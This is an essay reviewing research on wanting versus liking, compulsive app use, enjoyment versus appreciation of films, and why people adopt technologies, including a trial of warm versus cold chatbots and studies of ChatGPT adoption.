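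| Change to dopamine | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key reward areas | They never ate, drank or pursued any reward unaided | Normal reactions to a sweet solution in the mouth |
| Researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems | Rats pursued and ate more food | No increase |
| Drugs suppressed dopamine in people | People reported less | No decrease |
| Parkinson's disease depleted dopamine in people | Some patients were apathetic about rewards | Normal ratings of sugar and milkshakes |

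The depleted rats' facial reactions could still change, so they were probably not fixed reflexes unrelated to pleasure. After researchers trained the rats to dislike the sweet taste, the rats gaped at it. A drug that does not act on dopamine also increased their positive reactions to a different sweet taste.

Another worry is that dopamine is important for movement, so the depleted rats may have wanted food but been unable to go and get it. The other rows of the table make this less likely to be the full explanation, because trouble with moving doesn't explain why extra dopamine makes rats pursue food without liking it more, or why people with suppressed dopamine say they want things less. A rat's face is still only an indicator of liking, since nobody can check what the rat feels. The human ratings help here because they show the same pattern with a completely different measure of liking.

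### How cues gain their pull

People usually need more of a drug over time to get the same effect, which is called tolerance. Some effects grow instead, which is called sensitisation. Rats that take cocaine in repeated binges, with pauses between them, come to release more dopamine in response to it and work harder to get it. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge combined this finding with their work on taste to explain addiction:

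1. Repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes the dopamine system of a vulnerable person react more strongly to the drug and its cues.
2. This change lasts for months or years after the person stops.
3. Dopamine produces wanting but not liking, so the pull of the drug grows even if the pleasure stays the same or declines.

The stronger pull comes in bursts, mostly when a person comes across a cue in a place where they could take the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until it nears its end. Stress can make the bursts stronger. The theory therefore explains why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have gone, which would be puzzling if they took drugs only to relieve those symptoms.

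Robinson and Berridge do not claim that everyone who uses a drug becomes sensitised. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people take drugs for ordinary reasons, such as fitting in or having fun.

### Studies of compulsive checking

If social media can sensitise people as drugs do, the heaviest users should report stronger urges to use it than lighter users do, but no more enjoyment. *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites* (Ihssen and Wadsley, 2020) looked for this pattern in online surveys, mostly of students at Durham University. The surveys measured liking with statements such as "Using social media makes me happy" and wanting with statements about strong urges to check it. Among the 240 people who answered both sets, wanting correlated at 0.57 with how often they checked social media and at 0.63 with problems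 such as failed attempts to cut down. The correlations for liking were close to zero (0.02 and −0.04).

Wadsley and Ihssen, in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (2022), registered their predictions and then surveyed 411 people aged 18 to 30 from several countries. The table shows the share of variation in each outcome that liking explained alone, and the additional share that wanting explained when they added it. This order favours liking, because it attributes to liking any variation that the two explain jointly.

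| Outcome | Liking, first study | Added by wanting, first study | Liking, second study | Added by wanting, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic use | 0.1% | 43.4% | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| Frequency of checking | 0.9% | 32.5% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Time spent | 1.8% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The second study supports a weaker claim than the first. Wanting still predicted checking and problems better than liking did, but people who enjoyed social media more also checked it more often, contrary to the prediction. Wadsley and Ihssen conclude that liking is the better predictor of time spent. The difference is very small, though. With both in the model, the standardised coefficients were 0.171 for liking and 0.156 for wanting, and the two correlated at 0.38. The correlation between wanting and time must therefore be

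$$0.156 + 0.38 \times 0.171 \approx 0.22,$$

so wanting alone would explain about 4.9% of the variation in time, against 5.3% for liking.

The wording of the questions may explain some of these results. All four wanting statements in the first study are about checking, including on waking and before bed, so it isn't surprising that they predict checking better than time spent. The study's measure of problems also includes urges to use social media more and restlessness when unable to check it, so part of the correlation of 0.63 comes from overlap between the questions.

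Wadsley and Ihssen also tried to measure wanting without asking about it. People saw app logos on a picture of a phone and pressed one key to move towards the phone or another to move away. They moved towards social media logos faster than towards the logos of apps such as Maps and Weather (666 against 784 milliseconds), and were slightly slower to move away from them (745 against 725). But approach speed explained under 2% of the variation in how often people checked, and was unrelated to problems. Most young adults may feel some pull towards these logos, whether or not their use is compulsive.

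The evidence on reactions to cues was similarly disappointing. In the first study, people who said more strongly that a logo made them want to check the app also tended to have more problems, with a correlation of 0.44. In the second, Wadsley and Ihssen subtracted each person's ratings of unrelated logos, and the correlation fell to 0.08, which could be chance. They had also changed the measure of problems, which may have contributed to the drop. Even after the subtraction, reactions to the logo had a correlation of 0.21 with how often people checked the app.

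### Drinks, drugs and television series

*The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of substance with ten behaviours, including gaming, shopping and social media use. The 749 participants, recruited through social media and a Hungarian news site, reported which of these they had done too much in the past year. For each one, they imagined a scene, such as sitting in front of their favourite drink. They rated how they would feel before, during and after, as a measure of liking, and how much willpower they would need to resist or stop, as a measure of wanting.

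A question about willpower can reveal a pull that a question about what people want might miss. For example, a person recovering from alcohol problems may truthfully say that they don't want a drink at a party, yet need great effort to refuse one.

Heavier use went with more wanting at all three points, with standardised slopes of 0.23 before, 0.18 during and 0.48 after. It went with slightly less liking before and during (−0.09 and −0.07). Wanting followed a broadly similar pattern for substances and behaviours, as one would expect if sensitisation affects both. But the largest slope is doubtful, because the measure for "after" was how much willpower people said they would need to abstain for the next 24 hours. People who do something every day find it harder to skip a day, even if they love it.

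Another limitation is that File and colleagues asked about wanting and liking only for things that people said they overdid. Someone who happily plays games for four hours a day would not have rated gaming. Leaving out happy heavy users makes the study less likely to find that liking rises with use.

All of these surveys also compare different people at one time, whereas sensitisation is a change within a person. Strong urges may lead people to check more often, frequent checking may produce the urges, or loneliness may cause both. To show sensitisation, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find that their wanting grew while their liking did not.

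### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to this. The trial assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity at different strengths. The warmest versions joked and expressed emotions and interest in a relationship, while the coldest were formal and avoided all this.

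After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. People's sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. Those who had talked to warm versions also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future.

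Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the warmth must have caused these differences, but it is less certain that they show wanting. The study measured wanting by sadness at parting, which isn't the same as an urge to return. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. People may be sad on the last day of a holiday because they enjoyed it. Participants also had their conversations at scheduled times, so the study could not show whether they would have come back more often by choice. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but on average the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly.

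Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by how their own ratings had changed:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at parting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness at parting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% of participants in the top right as showing signs of a developing dependency. Sadness rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, we would expect about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) to show both. The actual share is lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together, as they usually do.

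The comparison between versions is better evidence of a divergence between wanting and liking. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the top-right group. Among people who also discussed personal matters rather than politics, it was about one more for every 11. With an effect this modest, wanting and liking could still move together for most people.

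### One reward system or two?

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls starts from the normal case, in which people seek what they enjoy. He argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that one set of genes and associated brain systems defines what is rewarding for both motivation and emotion. Motivation is the state of acting to get an anticipated reward, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward does or does not arrive. For example, a hungry animal works for food it sees and then finds the taste pleasant. Once the animal is full, the food is no longer rewarding, and the animal stops working for it.

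On Rolls's account, animals normally want what they like, so wanting without liking would be an exception that needs a special explanation. The account is appealing because, if genes specified separately what animals pursue and what they enjoy, the two could easily diverge, and an animal might spend its life pursuing things that did it no good.

Robinson and Berridge can accept most of this. They think that wanting and liking usually agree, and they explain the exceptions by sensitisation. The disagreement is about whether the same reward value drives both. If it does, it is hard to explain why the rats reacted to sugar as pleasant but did nothing to obtain it. Someone who thinks it does could answer that the genes mark sugar as rewarding only once, and that the damage cut the route from this value to action. But even then the later steps can fail separately, so an analyst should know that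 a visit may not be a sign of pleasure.

Rolls's objection is therefore mainly about how often people want something they do not enjoy. Without a reason to suspect sensitisation, it is sensible to assume that a person who keeps opening an app gets something out of it.

### Habit as a rival explanation

People may also open an app without wanting or liking it. Once an action has become a habit, a cue triggers it automatically, and Rolls notes that the action continues even if the reward has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge quote the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's story about telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so without noticing.

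Many phone checks are probably like this. Ben, who opens a website whenever he waits for the kettle, may feel no urge to do it. He might score low on a survey about urges, but his log would look much like that of someone with a craving.

Some researchers test for habit by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. Robinson and Berridge point out that this test cannot distinguish habit from sensitised wanting, because both can persist after the reward loses its value. How people respond to obstacles is more informative. Someone addicted to a drug may have to find money, track down a new seller and negotiate a price, and these actions cannot be automatic if the problems are different every day. Some habit theorists reply that addictive habits have a special compulsive quality, but if that quality is a strong motivation, they have moved towards incentive salience.

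Logging everyone out of an app overnight would be a similar test to moving Ben's icon. Someone acting from habit would see the login page and put the phone down, while someone with a strong urge would reset a forgotten password to get back in. The test would distinguish habit from motivation but not wanting from liking, because people also reset passwords for apps they enjoy.

Some evidence suggests that frequent checking isn't all habit. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, asked 411 young adults why they used social media. Frequent checking was mostly associated with seeking approval, comparing oneself with others, fear of missing out and a desire for enjoyable content. But people who check from habit might give the same reasons afterwards, because those are the reasons anyone would give for using social media.

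### Can people report what they want?

Incentive salience can work without awareness. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, but a questionnaire would not have recorded this wanting, because they insisted that both buttons gave a placebo and that they had sampled them equally.

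A person who rates how much they want to use an app may instead be reporting a plan, an expectation of pleasure or a guess based on how often they use it. The guess is the most troublesome for studies of how often people check an app, because ratings based on past use would predict checking even if they did not measure wanting.

*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reviews indirect tests that infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. In three large analyses of the best-known test, scores predicted behaviour only weakly and added little to what people said about themselves. Meissner and colleagues think one reason is that such tests usually measure liking, while behaviour may depend more on wanting. The key-pressing task with app logos was designed to measure wanting, but it also did poorly.

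Questionnaires can still be useful if they ask about wanting and enjoyment separately. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes one that asks how pleasant it would be to eat a favourite food and, separately, how much the person wants to eat it. People also notice some of their urges, particularly when they try to resist them, so it makes sense to ask about willpower. But someone may have an urge despite giving a low rating, and a high rating doesn't show that dopamine is responsible.

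### From the laboratory to the phone

The finding that wanting and liking can come apart is well supported, by experiments that changed dopamine in both directions and by similar results in people. The evidence that addictive drugs widen the gap is also good, although researchers still discuss its scope even among drugs, as in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*

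It is much less certain that ordinary apps widen the gap between wanting and liking. Cocaine acts on the dopamine system directly, while a notification can affect it only through what a person has learned to expect. None of the studies of social media or chatbots described here measured dopamine, and habit or pre-existing differences between people explain the survey results about as well as sensitisation does. Experiments on rats with brain damage do not show that someone who looks at their phone 60 times a day is addicted. In Wadsley and Ihssen's survey, 29.9% of people believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6.2% met the threshold on a standard questionnaire.

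Most people probably want mostly what they like, but for a minority the urge to check an app has probably grown stronger than their enjoyment of it. If so, how often people open an app would be a worse guide to enjoyment than it looks, especially among the most frequent users. A company could investigate by asking a random sample of new users, over several months, to rate how strong the urge was just before they opened the app and how much they enjoyed it just after. If the urge ratings rise while the enjoyment ratings fall, and people will still go to some trouble to open the app, the extra visits are a reason for concern.

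## Can people value what they do not enjoy?

People can crave an app without enjoying it, and they can also think highly of a film that gave them little pleasure. A viewer might cry through the ending of *Schindler's List*, a film about the Holocaust that runs over three hours, and call it one of the best films they have ever seen, but not call it fun. Sad films also draw large audiences. Oliver and Bartsch point out in *Appreciation as Audience Response* (2010) that the two most successful films at the box office when they wrote were dramas, *Gone with the Wind* and *Titanic*.

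Some studies have found that sad people sometimes prefer sombre films and mournful songs. Mood management theory, which holds that people choose media to improve their mood and to become calmer or more excited as needed, does not easily explain this. The theory has a lot of support, including evidence that people in a bad mood often prefer comedies. Perhaps sad people feel better after seeing someone worse off, or hope to learn how to cope. Another suggestion is that viewers have feelings about their feelings, so they can be sad about the characters and glad to be moved by them.

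Psychologists who study entertainment have borrowed a distinction from ancient ethics. In the hedonic tradition, living well means having pleasure and avoiding pain. In the eudaimonic tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, it means fulfilling your potential or finding meaning. Psychologists call the hedonic response to a film enjoyment and the eudaimonic response appreciation. Oliver and Bartsch define appreciation as a state in which viewers see a deeper meaning, feel moved and want to think more about the thoughts and feelings the film prompted. The same film can produce both responses. Appreciation also differs from considered approval, because a person can decide on reflection that an evening watching a silly comedy was well spent without finding the film meaningful or moving.

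### Fun, suspense and being moved

To find out whether viewers make this distinction, Oliver and Bartsch had 141 people complete sentences such as "I really like a movie when the movie makes me ___". They used the answers to write 80 statements, 16 each about fun, suspense, artistic value, profound meaning and lasting impressions. Then 268 American undergraduates rated the last full-length film they had seen.

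In a factor analysis, five factors explained 56% of the variance. Fun, suspense and lasting impression each had their own factor, while being moved and being made to think shared one. The fifth factor covered complaints of every kind, from dragging on to being too shallow. Viewers apparently find it easier to say what was good about a film than what was missing, so it may be hard to tell from a bad rating which kind of reward the film failed to provide.

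Oliver and Bartsch kept the three best statements for each of the other four factors:

| Scale | One of its statements | Reliability | Average out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | "I had a good time watching this movie" | 0.89 | 6.20 |
| Suspense | "The movie was suspenseful" | 0.80 | 3.95 |
| Moving and thought-provoking | "I was moved by this movie" | 0.85 | 3.85 |
| Lasting impression | "This movie will stick with me for a long time" | 0.88 | 4.81 |

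In a new analysis of these 12 statements, each loaded at 0.60 or more on its own factor and 0.23 or less on any other. Oliver and Bartsch allowed the factors to correlate but don't report by how much. A later survey gives some idea, though it used different questions. In *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, Wirz, Eden and colleagues (2025) asked 536 people in the United States and Germany about the last time they watched television for entertainment. Hedonic and eudaimonic scores correlated at 0.42, so each explained about 18% of the variation in the other.

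In their second study, Oliver and Bartsch randomly assigned 285 students to different lists of films. The serious list included *Schindler's List* and *Hotel Rwanda*, the light one *American Pie* and *Wedding Crashers*, and the action one *Casino Royale* and *Saw*. Students chose the film they liked best from their list and rated it. (A fourth group rated the last film they had seen.)

| List | Fun | Suspense | Moving and thought-provoking | Enjoyment | Appreciation |
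|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 5.62 | 4.81 | 6.19 | 5.80 | 6.53 |
| Light | 6.35 | 2.81 | 3.22 | 6.45 | 4.64 |
| Action | 5.71 | 5.14 | 3.35 | 5.87 | 4.70 |

Students appreciated the serious films most, but they also enjoyed them a good deal, partly because they picked their favourites, which ruled out most films that anyone had hated watching. The study therefore shows that people can value a film more than their enjoyment would suggest, but it is weaker evidence that they value films they don't enjoy at all. With the type of film held constant, being moved predicted appreciation (standardised coefficient 0.58) but not enjoyment (0.03). Fun mainly predicted enjoyment (0.65, compared with 0.12 for appreciation).

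Contrary to expectations, suspense had no correlation with enjoyment (0.01) and a moderate one with appreciation (0.35). More suspenseful films also left viewers with less pleasant emotions. A service that uses cliffhangers to keep people watching therefore shouldn't assume that they are enjoying themselves.

These scales measure how people respond to a film, which may differ from what they hoped to get out of it. *Entertainment as Pleasurable and Meaningful* (Oliver and Raney, 2011) reports four studies that developed separate measures of two motives, seeking pleasure and seeking truth. Seeking truth here means wanting to grapple with questions such as the purpose of life. Both motives predicted which kinds of entertainment people preferred. But someone can choose a film in search of insight and find none, so choosing it for that reason doesn't show that they appreciated it.

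### Is appreciation enjoyment under another name?

There is a fairly strong case that enjoyment and appreciation tend to go together. In Oliver and Bartsch's first study, ratings of "I enjoyed this movie" and "I appreciated this movie" correlated at 0.51. In their third, 316 students on a film course watched up to three classic films in a cinema, and the correlation was above 0.65 for every film. The correlation was only 0.23 in the second study, but those students had just read in the questionnaire that people sometimes enjoy a film without appreciating it, or the reverse. Oliver and Bartsch admit that this instruction was somewhat suggestive.

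Some researchers also define enjoyment broadly enough to include appreciation. *Media enjoyment as need satisfaction* (Tamborini, Grizzard and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the satisfaction of needs, including competence and autonomy as well as pleasure. In the paper's studies, the needs for competence and autonomy and the need for pleasure both helped to explain how much people enjoyed video games. In *Video games as meaningful entertainment experiences*, Oliver, Bowman and colleagues asked 512 people to recall a game that was either particularly fun or particularly meaningful, and enjoyment was high in both groups.

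The best reply sets aside the two words and uses the scales for fun and for being moved, which students in the second study filled in before they read the suggestive instruction. Serious films scored almost three points higher than light ones for being moving and thought-provoking, and 0.7 points lower for fun. If both scales measured the same thing, serious films should have scored higher on both or lower on both. Both qualities could still be called enjoyment, but each would need its own score.

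There may also be a third kind of experience. Wirz and colleagues argue that some viewing is "psychologically rich", meaning novel, interesting or eye-opening, without being especially pleasant or meaningful. A documentary about octopuses might be an example. In their survey, a model with three factors fitted the answers better than any model with two, although richness correlated with the eudaimonic score at 0.69. They suspect that some measures of appreciation have mixed richness with meaning, and "thought-provoking" could describe either.

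### Do the scales reward prestige?

Another worry is that people call a film meaningful because critics and teachers do. Three of the five films on the serious list had won the Oscar for best picture. Oliver and Bartsch had expected artistic value to form a separate factor, but statements with words like "artistic" and "aesthetic" loaded on the same factor as statements about being moved. Viewers may therefore find it hard to separate how a film affected them from how good they think it is as art.

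But prestige doesn't explain the results of the third study very well. *Blade Runner* is one of the most admired science fiction films, and these students were watching it for a film course, yet they gave it an average of only 3.31 out of 7 for being moving and thought-provoking, compared with 4.47 for *The Graduate*. Opinions of each film also varied widely, although its reputation was the same for everyone. A better test would be to show people an unknown film and tell a random half that it had won a prize.

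Research on short videos has a similar problem when it relies on what a video looks like. *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of political TikToks from Germany, has a category for eudaimonic entertainment. Its cues include sunsets, calm music, slow transitions and captions such as "What truly matters in life?" Researchers can use these cues to identify videos meant to move people, but not to tell whether viewers were moved. A viewer who has already seen many similar videos that evening may well not be moved.

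Asking viewers is more informative. Wirz, Nguyen and Möri (2026), in *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, surveyed 415 British adults who sometimes watched several videos in a row on both kinds of service. They randomly assigned each person to describe their last such session of either short videos or series episodes. The short-video group found what they watched less entertaining than the series group did. They also remembered it much less well, even though 57% of them were describing a session from the same day, compared with 11% of the series group.

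The survey included Oliver and Bartsch's statements about fun and about being moved, but Wirz, Nguyen and Möri averaged them with statements about richness into a single score. The result therefore doesn't show whether short videos were less fun, less meaningful or both.

### Choosing for tonight and for next week

If people value demanding films but find them less tempting, they should choose them more often for later than for now. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) reports an experiment that tested this. The paper defines a virtue as an option with a small drawback now and a large benefit later, and a vice as one with a small benefit now and a large drawback later. People choosing a film to watch immediately were more likely to pick a lowbrow one than people choosing for a later day.

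When people choose several films at once, a tendency to vary the selection is a rival explanation for what they pick. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, found that people choose more variety when they pick several things together than when they pick each one just before using it. Someone who selects three films together might add a drama only because the other two are comedies.

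In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to its customers. For a flat monthly fee, customers could keep three films at home for as long as they liked. When they returned one, the company sent the next available film from the customer's own list. Customers therefore chose films for the list in advance, but decided on the night which of the films at home to watch.

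Milkman and colleagues scored films by how far each was a "should" film, with mostly long-term benefits, or a "want" film, with mostly short-term ones. They had 145 Americans rate films on both scales and subtracted the want score from the should score. They then used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the library. The data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006.

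Customers kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation increase in how much of a "should" film it was. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Front Line*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented consecutively. Customers returned the later rental first in 13.3% of cases when the earlier one was more of a "should" film, and in 11.3% when it was less of one.

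These effects are small. Among customers with enough rentals for a separate estimate, only 55% kept "should" films longer, when chance alone would give about half. Documentaries had by far the strongest association with "should" scores, but with other features held constant, customers kept them only about 1% longer, a difference that could be due to chance, compared with about 5% longer for foreign films and 1.6% for dramas. People may put off films that take effort to follow as much as films that are good for them.

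Customers might also sensibly keep a serious film in reserve for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against this because customers kept "should" films for less extra time as they gained experience. The effect of one standard deviation fell from about 2.1% for a customer with average experience to 1.3% for one with much more. They reason that people would not have learned to reduce the delay if it had been a good idea. But a customer who learns that a replacement takes only two days to arrive also has less need for a reserve. Milkman and colleagues also asked 121 people who had once returned a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented earlier. Of these, 64.5% said the "want" film had appealed more when it was time to watch one, and 31.4% said they were saving the other for the right mood.

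### Do people say what sounds admirable?

The rental records are better evidence than what people say that they value serious films, because ordering a documentary takes one of three places that could have gone to something more tempting, and hardly anyone else sees the list. People may claim to value serious films only to look thoughtful, though the students in Oliver and Bartsch's first study don't seem to have been trying very hard to impress, since 150 of the 268 said the last film they had seen was a comedy. Rental customers might still order highbrow films to feel thoughtful, and they may have returned some unwatched, since the records show only when a disc came back.

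The objection is stronger for what people say about their own habits. In the TikTok and Netflix survey, people felt guiltier after watching short videos than after watching a series, but their guilt had no clear link to how long they had watched. The researchers had expected people to judge themselves more harshly after short videos because Netflix promotes binge-watching, while TikTok has a reputation for being addictive. Guilt about watching TikTok may therefore partly reflect that reputation.

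### What viewing time would show

Suppose a viewer has saved two films on a streaming service, a three-hour drama and a 100-minute comedy. On any given evening there is a 10% chance that they start the drama and a 40% chance that they start the comedy. They finish the comedy in one go, but they stop the drama after an hour to go to bed and watch the rest at the weekend. The expected viewing time on one evening, ignoring the weekend, is

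$$0.10 \times 60 = 6 \text{ minutes for the drama}, \qquad 0.40 \times 100 = 40 \text{ minutes for the comedy}.$$

| What the analyst counts | Drama | Comedy | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minutes on one evening | 6 | 40 | Comedy |
| Share completed on the night they start it | 33% | 100% | Comedy |
| Share completed once they have seen both | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Minutes watched once they have seen both | 180 | 100 | Drama |

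The drama does better than the comedy only in the last row, and only because it is longer. A dull three-hour film would do equally well if the viewer watched all of it. None of the rows would change if the viewer found the drama unforgettable and soon forgot the comedy.

If the viewer never gets round to watching the drama, its viewing time is zero, the same as for a film they would hate. The saved list can help tell the two apart, since people don't usually save films they expect to hate. But it can't show that the viewer would appreciate the drama, because they may have saved it only because a friend kept telling them to watch it.

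## Do people use a system because it is useful or because it is pleasant?

People also spend hours with software they neither enjoy nor admire, because it gets something done. Researchers have used questionnaires for decades to study why people use business software, and many start from the technology acceptance model.

Its best-known questionnaire comes from Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. In the model, two beliefs about a system shape a person's intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. Perceived ease of use also has an indirect route, because people may judge a program more useful if it takes less effort. Later versions added perceived enjoyment. People typically rate statements like these from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

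| Construct | What the person believes or plans | A typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Using the system would improve my performance at work | "This program would help me finish my work faster" |
| Perceived ease of use | Using it would take little effort | "This program would be easy to learn" |
| Perceived enjoyment | Using it is enjoyable in itself, whatever it does for my performance | "I have fun using this program" |
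| Intention | I am going to use it | "I plan to use this program in the next few months" |

Davis found in two studies that usefulness correlated more strongly with use than ease of use did. Ease of use correlated at 0.45 with current use in one study and at 0.59 with future use in the other. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw found that usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a program at the end of 14 weeks. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over that time, presumably because people had learned the program.

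### Enjoyment at work

Neither of the original beliefs is about pleasure, so *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivation to Use Computers in the Workplace* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1992) compared enjoyment with usefulness in two studies.

| | Word processing | Business graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Path from usefulness to intention | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Path from enjoyment to intention | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Variation in intention that the two explain together | 62% | 75% |

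The first two rows are path coefficients. Each is the average difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on the predictor but equal on the other predictors. If two people enjoy the word processor equally but one rates its usefulness one standard deviation higher, that person's intention to use it will tend to be 0.68 standard deviations higher. If they rate its usefulness equally but differ by one standard deviation in enjoyment, their intentions will tend to differ by only 0.16 standard deviations.

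Beliefs about usefulness and enjoyment affected use of the word processor only through intention, which correlated with use at 0.63. Multiplying each belief's effect on intention by 0.63 gives its effect on use, which is about 0.68 × 0.63 = 0.43 for usefulness and 0.16 × 0.63 = 0.10 for enjoyment.

It would be easy to conclude that pleasure hardly matters at work, but 0.16 is only the part of the link that enjoyment does not share with usefulness. With two predictors, the share of variation explained is

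$$R^2 = \beta_U^2 + \beta_E^2 + 2\,\beta_U\,\beta_E\,r,$$

where the two $\beta$s are the path coefficients and $r$ is the correlation between usefulness and enjoyment. Putting in the word-processing figures gives an $r$ of about 0.6. Enjoyment must then correlate with intention at about 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.6 = 0.57. By itself it would explain about a third of the variation in intentions, but it adds only about two percentage points to what usefulness explains.

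People who enjoyed the word processor generally intended to use it, but they also tended to find it useful. They may have enjoyed it because it worked well, or rated it as useful because they liked it, and the coefficients would be the same in both cases.

Davis and colleagues also found a positive interaction in both studies, meaning that enjoyment had a larger effect on people's intention to use the software when they thought it was useful. This makes sense for work, where people usually have little reason to use a program that is fun but doesn't help them do their job.

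### Systems that people use for fun

In 2004, van der Heijden distinguished utilitarian systems, which help people achieve something outside the system, from hedonic ones, which people use for pleasure. Designers of utilitarian systems, such as tax services, want productive use, while designers of hedonic ones, such as games, want prolonged use. Van der Heijden described using a purely hedonic system as "an end in itself" (quoted in Chesney, 2006). In van der Heijden's survey about a Dutch website for film lovers, enjoyment and ease of use were both better predictors of people's intention to use the site than usefulness was (summarised by tesschin in *Hedonic vs Utilitarian No.1*). Ease of use probably matters more on such a site because a clumsy page spoils the fun, whereas an employee will put up with a clumsy program that does something essential.

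But the film survey covered only one website, which is weak evidence for a rule about all leisure systems. Researchers who pooled 185 studies from 1992 to early 2011 found that enjoyment was equally relevant to the use of hedonic and utilitarian systems. This doesn't quite contradict the film survey, which compared enjoyment with usefulness on one site. Enjoyment could matter equally for spreadsheets and games, and still matter more than usefulness for games because usefulness matters less there. But the pooled result means an analyst can't assume people use a work program only for its results. Chesney adds that utilitarian and recreational systems are not opposite ends of one spectrum, so a system can be both very useful and great fun.

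### Habit as a third cause

Phones are a good test because people use them for both work and play. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, surveyed 1,512 mobile internet users in Hong Kong and asked them four months later how often they used six popular applications. Their model, UTAUT2, extends an earlier theory about employees by adding habit and hedonic motivation (the fun or pleasure of using a technology), among other factors.

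| | Correlation with intention | Path to intention | Correlation with use four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Hedonic motivation | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Habit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that hedonic motivation is a more important driver than usefulness outside organisations. Their table doesn't really support this, since the two path coefficients are almost equal and usefulness has slightly higher correlations. A safer conclusion is that the two matter about equally for a service that offers both.

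Habit predicted use more strongly than usefulness or pleasure did. Its direct path to use was 0.24, and it also had an indirect path through intention (0.32 from habit to intention and 0.33 from intention to use). Its total effect was therefore about 0.24 + 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.35, compared with 0.07 for usefulness and 0.08 for pleasure. Habit was also negatively correlated with hedonic motivation (−0.21), so people whose use was more automatic tended to find it slightly less fun. However, people who check their phones many times a day are likely to call it a habit, so part of habit's effect may come from asking about frequent use in two different ways.

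The causes also varied with combinations of age, gender and experience. Fun had the strongest effect on younger men who were new to the mobile internet, while habit had the strongest effect on older men with long experience. Adding such differences to the model raised the share of variation in intention that it explained from 44% to 74%. That gain is remarkably large, and it would be more convincing if the same combinations also improved the model in a new sample.

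### Chatbots

Generative AI mixes work and play even more closely than a phone does, because people use the same text box for both. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. Intention to use ChatGPT correlated at 0.56 with usefulness and 0.52 with hedonic motivation (the pleasure of using it). The highest correlation, 0.60, was with credibility, meaning how much people trusted its answers.

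Santini and colleagues then fitted a path model in which usefulness has a much larger effect than pleasure on people's intention to use ChatGPT. The direct path from usefulness to intention is 0.36, and a further 0.14 runs through people's attitude to ChatGPT, for a total of 0.50. The total for hedonic motivation, found by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results, is only about 0.19. But the model has no direct path from pleasure to intention. Pleasure can affect intention only by making ChatGPT seem more useful or easier to use, so the model can't show whether people plan to use it simply because it is fun. Much of the gap may therefore come from the researchers' decision to leave out that direct path.

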